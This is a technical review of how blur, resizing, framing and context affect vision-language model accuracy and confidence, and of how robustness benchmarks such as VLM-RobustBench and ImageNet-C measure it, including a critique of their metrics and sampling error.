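# How image quality and context affect vision-language models, and whether adaptive systems can cope

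## Vision-language models and the images they are given

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. The current Claude, GPT and Gemini models are VLMs, and so are open-weight families (models anyone can download and run) such as Qwen-VL, InternVL and Gemma. People use them to read documents, support medical diagnosis and identify whatever is in front of a phone camera.

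Most tests of vision-language models use sharp, well-framed pictures. In actual use, many pictures are blurry or badly lit, cut off half of the object, or show it somewhere unusual. The paper *CLEAR* (2026) calls image degradation "a routine part of real-world visual data, not an edge case". Degradation here means any change, other than a deliberate attack, that lowers image quality. Papers often call this "corruption".

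Blind people take flawed photographs more often than most, since they cannot check how a picture came out. For *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), researchers assembled 1,859 photographs of products taken by blind and low-vision people. Of these, 1,130 were blurred, misframed or rotated. The researchers labelled each product by type, brand and variety (soup, Campbell's, low-sodium tomato). Someone might hold up a can of this soup, take a photo of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels and ask a VLM whether the soup is low in sodium.

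### From photograph to answer

Providers cap image size because more pixels require more computation, so the photograph is usually shrunk first. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who send images to Claude, explains that Claude covers the image with square patches of 28 × 28 pixels. Each patch becomes one visual token, the unit in which the model processes an image. Claude 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, while other Claude models accept up to 1,568 of each. The system scales a larger image down to the biggest size that fits both limits. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6 Astra uses 32-pixel patches. By default it keeps a photograph of this size unchanged, but it has settings for smaller sizes.

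The table shows the results of applying both rules to the soup photograph. The last column gives the resulting height of some letters on the label that were 30 pixels tall in the original.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing (pixels) | Patches | Height of the letters (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,032 × 3,024 | 11,970 | 30 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 4,740 | 16 |
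| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,830 × 1,370 | at most 2,500 | 14 |
| Other Claude models | 1,269 × 952 | 1,564 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 384 | 192 | 4 |

Gemini 4 and Gemini 3 instead give each image a token budget. According to Google's *Media resolution*, the default is about 1,120 tokens, and a developer can set it anywhere from 280 to 2,240. So even without any blur or noise, the words "low sodium" may be legible to one system and lost in another. The person holding the can isn't told. Claude resizes images silently by default, though a developer can ask for an error message instead.

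Most open VLMs process the patches in a similar way. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. A vision encoder turns the patches into numerical vectors. A projector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

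Detail can also be lost between the encoder and the language model. In Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the projector merges each 2 × 2 group of neighbouring vectors into one token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 × 896 pixels then becomes 784 tokens, one for every 32 × 32 pixels. Google's Gemma 3 compresses images more heavily. It divides an image of that size into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, one for every 56 × 56 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A block of that size can hold several lines of nine-pixel print, all of which a single vector has to represent. Qwen3-VL partly compensates for the loss by also sending features from three different depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, which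 gives low-level detail a second route.

Token count is not a reliable measure of how much detail an image contains. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, gave two model families the same pictures at different sizes. InternVL resizes an image to fit a grid of at most twelve tiles, and it picks the grid mainly by the image's proportions. When the researchers raised the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels, InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70% of questions, while QwenVL's token count grew at least 34-fold. InternVL can therefore use as many tokens for a thumbnail as for a large photograph, even though the thumbnail contains less detail.

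Training does little to directly preserve small text in an image. Parikh and colleagues point out that the standard method scores only the text of the answer, usually with the encoder frozen, so the visual tokens are corrected only indirectly. Training does not penalize the projector for losing the words on a label if the model still answers correctly.

### When the answer does not come from the image

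A model can often answer correctly without using the image by relying on a language prior, which is what it can guess from the question and general knowledge. For example, a model asked for the flavour of a Campbell's soup could reasonably guess "tomato", and the answer would look the same as if it had read the label.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mathematically why training permits this. For a question Q, an image V and an answer A, the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it differ in training loss by exactly *I(A; V | Q)*. This is the conditional mutual information, or how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When the answer is nearly predictable from the question, the difference is close to zero, so training hardly distinguishes the two models.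 Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them. How predictable answers are from the questions varies widely. Across ten kinds of image, from chest X-rays to documents, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly with no image, while the accuracy gained from the image ranged from about 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another.

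A model's prior expectations can also override a clear image. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, show models a picture of a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. Asked what the boy wrote, most leading models reply 114, the correct answer to the sum. The team built 4,500 questions around real but unusual scenes, recorded each model's answer without the image, and then counted how often the model kept a wrong answer once it had the image. GPT-5.5 did so 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. The team chose these scenes to clash with expectation, so ordinary photographs should produce far fewer such errors. But if prior expectations can override a clear image, they should override a blurred one more easily.

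Models can also use the rest of the picture to fill in a missing object. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models yes/no questions about whether an object was present, after blacking out exactly that object's pixels. Seven open models still answered "yes" in 67% to 94% of cases. A black cut-out keeps the object's outline, which may explain part of this, so they also blacked out the whole rectangle around the object. The models still answered "yes" in 44% to 84% of cases. With no image at all, accuracy on the benchmark fell to near chance, so the models were using the picture, but not always the part the question was about.

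### Changes of quality, changes of context, and attacks

That experiment is a reason to distinguish an image's quality from its context. Quality is how faithfully the pixels record the scene, and context is everything in the image other than the object in question, mainly the background, the type of scene and the neighbouring objects.

Researchers have catalogued quality changes in several ways. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, list 49 of them:

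- blur, sensor noise and weather such as fog, rain or frost
- compression and pixelation
- loss of resolution, and resampling (shrinking or enlarging the image)
- shifts of brightness, contrast and colour
- rotation, shear and other geometric distortion
- things in the way, including watermarks and overlaid text

*Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups image damage by whether it arises at the camera (a dirty lens, motion blur), in transmission (compression), in the surroundings (darkness, turbulent air) or in later processing (a watermark, over-sharpening). For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), five crowdworkers marked whether each picture in a large set taken by blind photographers was blurry, too bright, too dark, obstructed (often by a finger), badly framed or in need of rotation. Model providers warn about some of the same problems. Anthropic's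 *Vision* mentions errors on low-quality, rotated and very small images, and OpenAI also warns about panoramic and fisheye images.

An object's context can change without any loss of sharpness, as when the soup can is photographed on a beach or among tins of paint. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tests image corruptions and background changes in separate experiments. This separation is useful in practice because sharpening a photograph does not help when an object's surroundings suggest the wrong answer. Some problems affect both quality and context, though. Bad framing may cut off half the label, which is a loss of quality, and the kitchen shelf, which is a loss of context. Fog also reduces both somewhat.

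In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the small change to the pixels that most harms one particular model, often a change that no person would notice. A model can be robust to such attacks but not to ordinary corruption, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to attack as a model's accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. They define robustness to corruption as its average accuracy over changes that nobody aimed at it, ideally weighted by how often each one occurs.

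### The ImageNet-C pattern

That 2019 paper also set the method that most later experiments follow. Hendrycks and Dietterich studied image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories without being asked a question. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and wrote programs to damage them in 15 ways, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each program imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise stands for low light, impulse noise for bit errors, and defocus blur for a lens out of focus. Where possible, details such as the pattern of fog vary from picture to picture. Each program runs at five levels of severity, so the resulting test set, ImageNet-C, contains 75 damaged versions of the original images.

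The design is useful because the correct label of every picture stays known, the clean version serves as a control, and anyone can repeat the test. Its rule was to train networks on clean images and keep the 15 corruptions for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions because they wanted to measure performance on damage that a network had not been trained on, and because earlier studies had found that a network tuned on one type of blur did not cope with other types. Classifiers had become much more accurate over several years but hardly any more robust by their relative measure, which compares a classifier's drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images with that of an older network.

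VLM researchers adopted the pattern almost unchanged. Saxena and colleagues reuse many of the same corruptions with new severity settings, and Parikh and colleagues apply the same four families to the images of standard VLM tests. They also inherited some limits. Severity describes a program's settings, or how bad the result looks to a person, and need not match the harm to a model. The 15 corruptions leave out bad framing, fingers over the lens and sideways pictures, which are all common in the blind photographers' collection. And a VLM, unlike a classifier, is given a question it can guess from, so its score on a ruined image means little unless it is compared with its score on no image.

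### Training for tolerance, or adapting to each image

Researchers disagree about whether to train models to tolerate variation in images or build systems that adjust to each image. Parikh and colleagues, for example, take the first approach. During training, they mask some visual tokens, add noise to others, and make the language model recover the clean features. They switch all of this off in use, so the gain requires no extra computation per image. Tang and colleagues take the second approach, objecting that tolerance training concentrates on the encoder and does not explain how the damage affected the answer. Their model first identifies the type and strength of the degradation, then reasons about its effect, at greater length when the damage is worse. The choice between the approaches depends largely on whether training can cover the flaws that turn up in use and whether a system can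 recognize a bad image from the image alone.

Adaptive deployment means running a model inside a system that adjusts its processing or decision to the quality or context of each input. Such a system can change three things.

An adaptive system can change the image through restoration, which makes a degraded picture look clean before the model receives it. *CLEAR* describes a variant for models that can generate images as well as interpret them, in which the model regenerates visual detail before answering. Existing models do not do this without training. A concern is that this method cannot recover print missing from the photograph. A generator can draw plausible letters on a soup can, but they are guesses, much like those a model makes from its language prior.

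Test-time adaptation changes a model, its prompt or its stored examples during use, based on unlabelled inputs. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) put a small adjustable filter in front of the image encoder and retune the encoder's early layers, because they argue that the cleanest image is not always the best one for a model.

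A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer when an answer is likely to be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or was the wrong one, but the training also made them decline some good images, between 3.5% and 25% across four training runs of one model. The training covered absent and mismatched images rather than poor ones, so a blurred label is a harder case. A system that declines can also ask for another photograph, which may be the only way to recover the small print on the soup can.

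## What a robustness test should measure

A robustness test runs a model on the same questions twice, once with clean images and once with altered ones. The usual measure is the accuracy drop, the difference between the two scores in percentage points. The drop is easy to misread because its size depends on how much the questions rely on the images and on which questions the testers sampled. It also doesn't measure the model's confidence, which may stay high while accuracy falls sharply.

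Saxena and colleagues report most of the common measures for the same nine models, which makes the measures easy to compare. They applied 42 of their 49 changes at three severities. The other seven, such as flipping the picture, were either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The questions come from MMBench, which mostly covers things visible in the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has exam-style questions in 30 subjects with ten answer choices each.

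In the formulas below, A(clean) is accuracy on clean images, A(c) is accuracy under setting c, and A(none) is accuracy with the image removed.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | D(c) = A(clean) − A(c) |
| Worst-case drop | the largest D(c) over all settings |
| Severe-failure rate | the share of settings where D(c) > 0.1 × A(clean) |
| Answer-flip rates | F₊ = share of questions that go from right to wrong; F₋ = share that go from wrong to right; D(c) = F₊ − F₋ |
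| Visual gain | V = A(clean) − A(none) |
| Relative corruption error | D(c) ÷ V |
| Mean corruption error | for each type of damage, the model's error rates summed over severities ÷ the same sum for a reference model; then the mean over types |

### The image's share of the score

Google's Gemma-3-12B shows why the drop alone is not enough to measure robustness. Its largest drop on MMMU-Pro is 9.9 points. The table compares that drop with what the images contributed in each collection.

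| Gemma-3-12B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 85.3% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy, no image | 41.2% | 22.2% |
| Visual gain | 44.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Share of the gain lost in a 9.9-point drop | 22% | 92% |
| Worst-case drop | 32.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Share of the gain lost in the worst case | 73% | 92% |

A loss of 9.9 points on MMMU-Pro removes nearly all of what the images add to the score, while the same loss on MMBench would remove less than a quarter. The worst-case drop is larger on MMBench in points but larger on MMMU-Pro as a share of the images' contribution. A relative corruption error of 100% means that the model scores the same with the damaged image as with no image, and anything higher means that it scores better without the image.

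The severe-failure rate has a related problem because its threshold is a tenth of clean accuracy. Gemma must lose 8.5 points on MMBench to register a severe failure, but only 3.3 on MMMU-Pro. It fails severely in 11 of the 133 settings on MMBench and in 36 on MMMU-Pro, although its largest losses are all on MMBench. Unlike the worst-case drop, the rate shows whether severe failures are widespread or confined to a few settings. But it also depends on which settings are tested. Thirty of the 133 alter colour or tone, and adding more harmless settings would lower every model's rate.

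Another common score, relative robustness, is A(c) ÷ A(clean). *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this score is too high for models that do little better than guessing on clean images. The paper tested models that match a picture to a list of labels, using images shrunk to as little as 16 × 16 pixels. One of these models, ALBEF, identified 2.7% of aircraft at full size and 1%, the accuracy of guessing, at the smallest size. Its relative robustness was 37%, among the highest scores. *LR0.FM* therefore multiplies the ratio by 1 − e^(−200E²), where E is clean accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. For ALBEF that factor is about 0.06, which lowers the score to 2%.

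Relative corruption error deals with the same problem by using the no-image score as a floor. One minus the relative corruption error is relative robustness with the no-image score subtracted from both terms: (A(c) − A(none)) ÷ (A(clean) − A(none)). For a VLM, the no-image score is a better floor than chance. Gemma scores 22.2% on MMMU-Pro without images, whereas random choice among ten options gives 10%.

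This correction is unreliable when the visual gain, its denominator, is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B has a visual gain of only 7.1 points and a worst drop of 7.4, so its relative corruption error is 104%. Saxena and colleagues call such settings "truly adversarial". But with 532 questions, a simple 95% interval for the visual gain runs from about 1.7 to 12.5 points, so the same drop could be anywhere from 59% to over 400% of the gain. It is therefore unclear whether the damaged images were worse than no images.

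The same model has a negative mean relative corruption error on MMMU-Pro, −6.8%. Visual gain is fixed for each model and collection, so this mean is the average drop in accuracy divided by the visual gain of 7.1. The average drop is therefore about −0.5 points, which means accuracy rose slightly when the images got worse. In a typical setting, about 13 answers turned wrong and 15 turned right. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model barely uses the images. They may be right, but the rise could also be due to chance errors on the clean images. Half a point is fewer than three questions, and all 133 drops are measured from the same clean score. If the model was unlucky on three borderline questions with the clean images, most settings would appear to improve accuracy. The 99 settings in which accuracy rose are therefore not independent confirmations.

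Visual gain also depends on how the no-image condition is set up. A model that refuses to answer without a picture gets a very low A(none), which inflates the gain. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, use two other controls: a plain grey image and a clean picture that belongs to a different question. They also point to DriveBench, a set of driving questions with a text-only condition. A swapped picture is the hardest of these controls to detect because the picture itself looks normal.

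### Comparison with a reference model

Mean corruption error comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on classifiers. Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference, which on MMBench is Gemma, so Gemma scores 100% and lower is better. InternVL3.5-8B scores 81%, although it lost more accuracy on damaged images, with an average drop that works out at 3.3 points against Gemma's 2.8. Its score is better because it made fewer mistakes on clean images, 10.9% against 14.7%.

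Qwen3-VL-30B has the best mean corruption error, 63%, and its error rate on clean images is also 63% of Gemma's. The metric is sensible for finding the model with the fewest wrong answers on bad images, but it is a poor measure of how much those images hurt a model's performance.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative measure avoids this by comparing accuracy drops instead of error rates. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) calls it "relative Corruption Error". It is unrelated to visual gain.

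### Answers that change in both directions

The accuracy drop is the number of harmful flips minus the number of helpful ones, so a small drop can hide many flips. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, shifted pictures sideways or vertically without changing their meaning. With Qwen3-VL-2B, 694 right answers became wrong (harmful flips) and 618 wrong answers became right (helpful flips). The net loss was 76 right answers, although 1,312 answers had flipped.

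Papers define the flip rate differently, so their figures are often not comparable. Saxena and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong, in one place as a share of all questions and in another as a share of those the model first got right. Wani and colleagues count any change of answer, and report the share of trials that flipped and the share of images that flipped at least once. These are 6.2% and 16.8% for shifted images. For rescaled images both are 7.9%, as they would be with a single trial per image. Rescaling is therefore worse per trial, but shifting looks about twice as bad per image, probably because each shifted image had more trials.

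Flips are useful partly because they can be counted without knowing the correct answers. Koddenbrock and colleagues use a label flip probability, the share of damaged versions of an image for which the model's answer differs from its answer on the clean image. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) goes further and uses the stability of small open models to predict whether much larger closed models are right.

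However, a model's answers can be stable and still wrong. A model that answers "yes" to everything never flips. And if blur has erased the words "low sodium" from a soup can, the best response is to switch from "yes" to "I can't tell", which counts as a failure under this measure.

### Confidence

Testers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number or, if they have access, read the probability it assigned to its answer. They commonly use three measures to evaluate either kind of confidence.

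Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It penalises confident mistakes most. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

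Suppose a model states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is a respectable 0.09. But its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so a user can't use it to decide which answers to check.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photographs. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. It looked well calibrated on clean images, where accuracy was 99%. In severe darkness, accuracy fell to 22% but average stated confidence was still 0.87, and calibration error reached 0.65.

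Ferdous also rescaled the model's stated confidence using a correction fitted to clean images. This cut calibration error on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it to 0.756 in the dark. Judging from these errors, the correction had raised confidence to about 0.98, which is appropriate only for a model that is right 99% of the time.

Ferdous prefers AUROC for this reason, and reports that internal probability detects errors far better than stated confidence, with 0.92 against 0.49 on clean images. But only one of the model's 100 answers on those images was wrong. Under strong glare there were 13 errors, and the gap was smaller, 0.91 against 0.69, with overlapping intervals. In severe darkness, with 78 errors, internal probability scored 0.62 and stated confidence 0.68. Internal probability is probably the better signal in moderate conditions, but the study has too few errors to estimate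 by how much.

Earlier work on other models also found stated confidence unreliable. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three older commercial models and found that their confidence estimates got worse as corruption increased, mostly through overconfidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that models were miscalibrated across many tasks, though models that reason with images were less so.

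Fauzan and Surya tracked accuracy and confidence together as simulated fog thickened. Five small models had to identify the object inside a red box from four options. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, four of the models were guessing, yet their average internal confidence was still between 0.68 and 0.84. Accuracy had fallen halfway to chance at 12 to 16 metres, but confidence in those four models had not fallen halfway even in the thickest fog. Their confidence would therefore fall halfway, if at all, only at a visibility at least 6.2 times lower than their accuracy did.

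The opposite case, where accuracy holds but confidence weakens, is harder to notice because accuracy records only which option came first. If damage cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves 0.2 on each of three others, the model still answers correctly, but its margin is much smaller, so another disturbance could more easily change its answer.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, looked for such losses in 13 models, using 19 types of damage. For each answer, they measured the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Damage increased this distance by an average of 0.019 when the answer stayed right and 0.679 when it went from right to wrong. So answers can lose support without changing, but most of the harm showed up as wrong answers. The hidden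 loss was slight on average, though much worse in a few cases.

### Sampling error

Running every question through 133 settings takes a lot of computation, so Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each collection, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. Another fifth would have given somewhat different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is accuracy and n is the number of questions. For Gemma this is 1.2 points on MMBench and 2.0 on MMMU-Pro. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so Gemma's 33.0% on MMMU-Pro could reflect a true score from 29% to 37%. If two scores come from separate sets of questions and have similar standard errors, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either score.

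Saxena and colleagues fix the random seed that generates the damage to each image, which guarantees that a rerun on the same questions gives the same result. From this they argue that cases where milder damage hurts more than stronger damage "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance". That conclusion does not follow, because the results could still differ with other questions or another random pattern of noise on the same pictures.

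Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between repeated answers to the same question

Wang imagines two models that each always give the same answer to a given question. One gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and the other gets 52. The random choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5, so the difference is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

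Making a model's answers deterministic may not reduce the total variance. Miller gives the example of a true/false test in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between repeated answers is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. If the model always gives its likelier answer, the variance between repeated answers falls to zero, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total stays the same.

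The claim about severity needs particular care because the count of reversals includes any case where the order is off by even one question. A reversal appeared in 30% of low-to-high severity sequences on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If damage had no effect and the three scores differed only by chance, five of the six possible orders, or 83%, would count as reversals. Many settings on MMMU-Pro had almost no effect, so chance could account for a good part of the 56%, but it does not explain every reversal. Light glass blur, which scrambles pixels as frosted glass does, lowered Gemma's MMBench score by 10.7 points, while heavy glass blur lowered it by 5.5, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors even by the cruder method.

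A paired comparison is more precise, since the clean and damaged images go with the same questions. The published percentages for Gemma under light glass blur correspond to these counts:

| 869 MMBench questions | Right with blur | Wrong with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Right with clean image | 618 | 123 |
| Wrong with clean image | 30 | 98 |

The drop is (123 − 30) ÷ 869, or 10.7 points. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's paired formula reduces to √((F₊ + F₋ − D²) ÷ n), which gives a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 if the two scores are treated as unrelated. Pairing helps more when few answers change. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, pairing cuts the standard error in a typical setting from 2.8 points to about 1.0, which is still larger than the half-point difference that produced that model's negative score.

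Testing more settings does not make up for having few questions. Applying 133 settings to 869 questions yields over 115,000 answers, but answers about the same picture tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that ignoring such clusters made one reading test's standard error three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy of resampling whole questions with all their variants. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Using all of MMBench and MMMU-Pro would more than halve the standard errors here.

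Picking out the worst of 133 settings also introduces a bias, because the setting with the largest measured drop is likely to be one where chance made the drop look bigger. If all 133 settings were harmless and their errors were independent, the largest measured drop would still average about 2.6 standard errors, or 2.6 points for a model whose drops have a standard error of 1 point.

Real settings differ in their effects and share the same questions, so the bias is usually smaller than this. It matters most when several settings are nearly tied. For Gemma on MMMU-Pro, two settings tie for the largest drop at 9.9 points, and another follows at 9.6. On MMBench, the worst setting lowers the score by 32.1 points and the next type of damage lowers it by 23.4, so chance hardly affects the choice. A tester can avoid the problem by finding the worst setting with half the questions and measuring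 its drop with the other half.

### Matching the test to the use

A precise result is of little help if the test applies the wrong damage, and severity levels are a poor guide to the damage applied. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared two software packages that both offer "Gaussian Blur" at levels 1 to 5 and found that the levels did not match. Even within one package, level 3 blur and level 3 noise can differ greatly in strength.

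They recommend publishing a measured strength next to each level of damage, using standard formulas for how much the damaged picture differs from the original. They add that this measurement describes only the picture. Saxena and colleagues' results support this, because some barely visible damage reduced models' performance more than damage that looked severe.

Becker and colleagues also record where each type of damage arises, because blur from an unfocused lens differs in structure from blur caused by a moving camera or a phone's smoothing software.

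Physical units can show whether a test's numbered levels reach the conditions in which models fail. Fauzan and Surya estimate that the five standard fog levels from ImageNet-C correspond to visibility of 55 to 110 metres. Their models' accuracy stayed within 5 points of its value on clean images at all five levels and collapsed only in much thicker fog, so a test that stopped at level 5 would have missed the collapse. The distances are approximate because a program estimated them from a single photograph of each scene, but an error in that scale would shift the visibility figures for the standard levels and the collapse together.

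Koddenbrock and colleagues built DeepBench to choose suitable image damage for each field. A user describes the field in words, and a language model (GPT-4o in their tests) picks from a fixed list of image changes. The researchers repeated the request ten times for each of six fields and kept the changes that the model picked in a majority of runs. It picked brightness, contrast and rotation for almost every field, as well as clouds for satellite images and grid distortion for manufacturing. As a check, the researchers listed beforehand which changes were obviously relevant to each field and which were implausible.

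This is an easy way to get a reasonable first list. But the model's choices can be consistent without necessarily being realistic, and it can only pick faults that are on the list it is given. The tasks are also less realistic than the damage. The medical task is to identify the type of scan, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, not to make a diagnosis. The manufacturing task uses a dataset made for finding defects, but only requires identifying the product in the picture. The three models in the study choose from given labels instead of writing answers, so their scores are little evidence of how well a VLM can read small print.

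Combining results from several fields can also hide the result that matters to a particular user. Pathak and colleagues ranked 66 model versions by their average robustness over 15 datasets. This ranking was nearly the same as the one for ImageNet alone, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would mean identical orders), but its correlation with the ranking for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was 0.26. They then searched for dataset weights that would represent the outliers better, which raised EuroSAT's correlation to 0.49 and lowered the average correlation from 0.89 to 0.87. The weights are meant for comparing these particular models and don't reflect how often people use each kind of image, so the EuroSAT result is a better guide for someone who works with satellite images than either average.

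### Averages and worst cases

The argument for averages is that users meet a mixture of conditions. Suppose the damage that lowers Gemma's MMBench score by 32.1 points affects one photograph in a hundred. The average loss across all photographs is then about a third of a point. A mild blur that lowers the score by only 3 points but affects a fifth of photographs does more harm, with an average loss of 0.6 points. Averages are also less sensitive to a single lucky or unlucky result. But an average over 133 settings treats every setting as equally common, which would not be true of any real collection of photographs.

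The argument for measuring worst cases is that different users face different conditions. Saxena and colleagues give the example of software that resizes every image before the model receives it. If that software uses the most harmful kind of resizing, its users get the worst case every time, and an average over other people's photographs doesn't reflect the performance they get. A hospital or a car maker may also care more about the conditions that make the system unusable than about how it handles a typical image.

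A tester can keep making the conditions harsher until the image is entirely black, so a worst-case result is meaningful only within a stated range of plausible conditions.

The average loss and the worst-case loss can also favour different models. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B loses about 2.1 points on average and 33.9 at worst, while InternVL3.5-4B loses 3.5 on average and 30.5 at worst. The difference between the worst cases is too small to be reliable with 869 questions, so the average is the better basis for choosing between these two. For a particular use, the best measure would be the one Hendrycks and Dietterich had in mind, an average weighted by how often each condition occurs, reported with the loss under the worst plausible condition. The weights have to come from photographs that people actually take.

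## Experiments that degrade the image

The test by Saxena and colleagues, which covers 133 settings, is one of the broadest experiments on artificially damaged images. Its main finding is that damage a person would hardly notice can reduce a model's performance more than damage that looks severe.

Saxena and colleagues first tested nine open-weight models that answer directly: three from the Qwen3-VL family, three from InternVL3.5, two from Molmo2, and Gemma-3-12B. For the ICML conference, they extended the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the main figures stayed the same. The table gives average losses for the original nine, in percentage points.

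| Change | Setting | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsample") | strongest | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic warping | strongest | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur | strongest | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Vertical flip | on/off | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | on/off | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur | mildest | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | on/off | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | on/off | 3.2 | 0.4 |

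All nine models scored lowest on MMBench under the strongest enlargement. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the 42 mildest settings lowered the MMBench score by a point or less. Losses on MMMU-Pro were smaller in points but could be larger as a share of the visual gain. Strong zoom blur removed about 78% of that gain on MMMU-Pro and 25% on MMBench.

Some damage that looks severe barely lowered scores. Heavy JPEG compression lowered MMBench scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. In the paper's main comparison, cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered the nine models' scores by 1.6 points on average.

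That last figure may be too low. Elsewhere the paper gives a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, but that can't be right, because darkening turned only 3.1% of their answers from right to wrong. Across all nine models, it turned 4.2% of answers from right to wrong, so the average loss is at most 4.2 points. That is about half the loss from mild glass blur, so the comparison still holds.

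Model families differ in what harms them. Strong shot noise, which imitates a sensor that receives too little light, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and InternVL's by 12.4, but Qwen's by only 5.1 and Molmo's by 5.6. Size matters less. On MMBench, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a loss about 1.4 points smaller in the InternVL family and 0.4 points smaller in the Qwen family, though each estimate rests on three models. On MMMU-Pro the larger Qwen models lost more, probably because images help them more, adding 17 points to the score of the largest model and 7 to that of the smallest. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, with 14 kinds of damage, that also found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness.

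### Why stronger glass blur did less harm

Glass blur scrambles nearby pixels and smooths the picture. Like Gemma, the Qwen and InternVL models lost more accuracy to it at the low setting than at the high one. As severity rose, the Qwen models' losses fell from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points, and the InternVL models' losses fell from 9.8 to 8.3 to 7.1.

The anomaly may come from how the paper defines severity rather than from the models. The appendix lists only one number that changes with severity, the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the program scrambles the pixels equally at every level, the higher levels just smooth over more of the jagged edges that the scrambling creates. The "low" setting could then be the harshest of the three.

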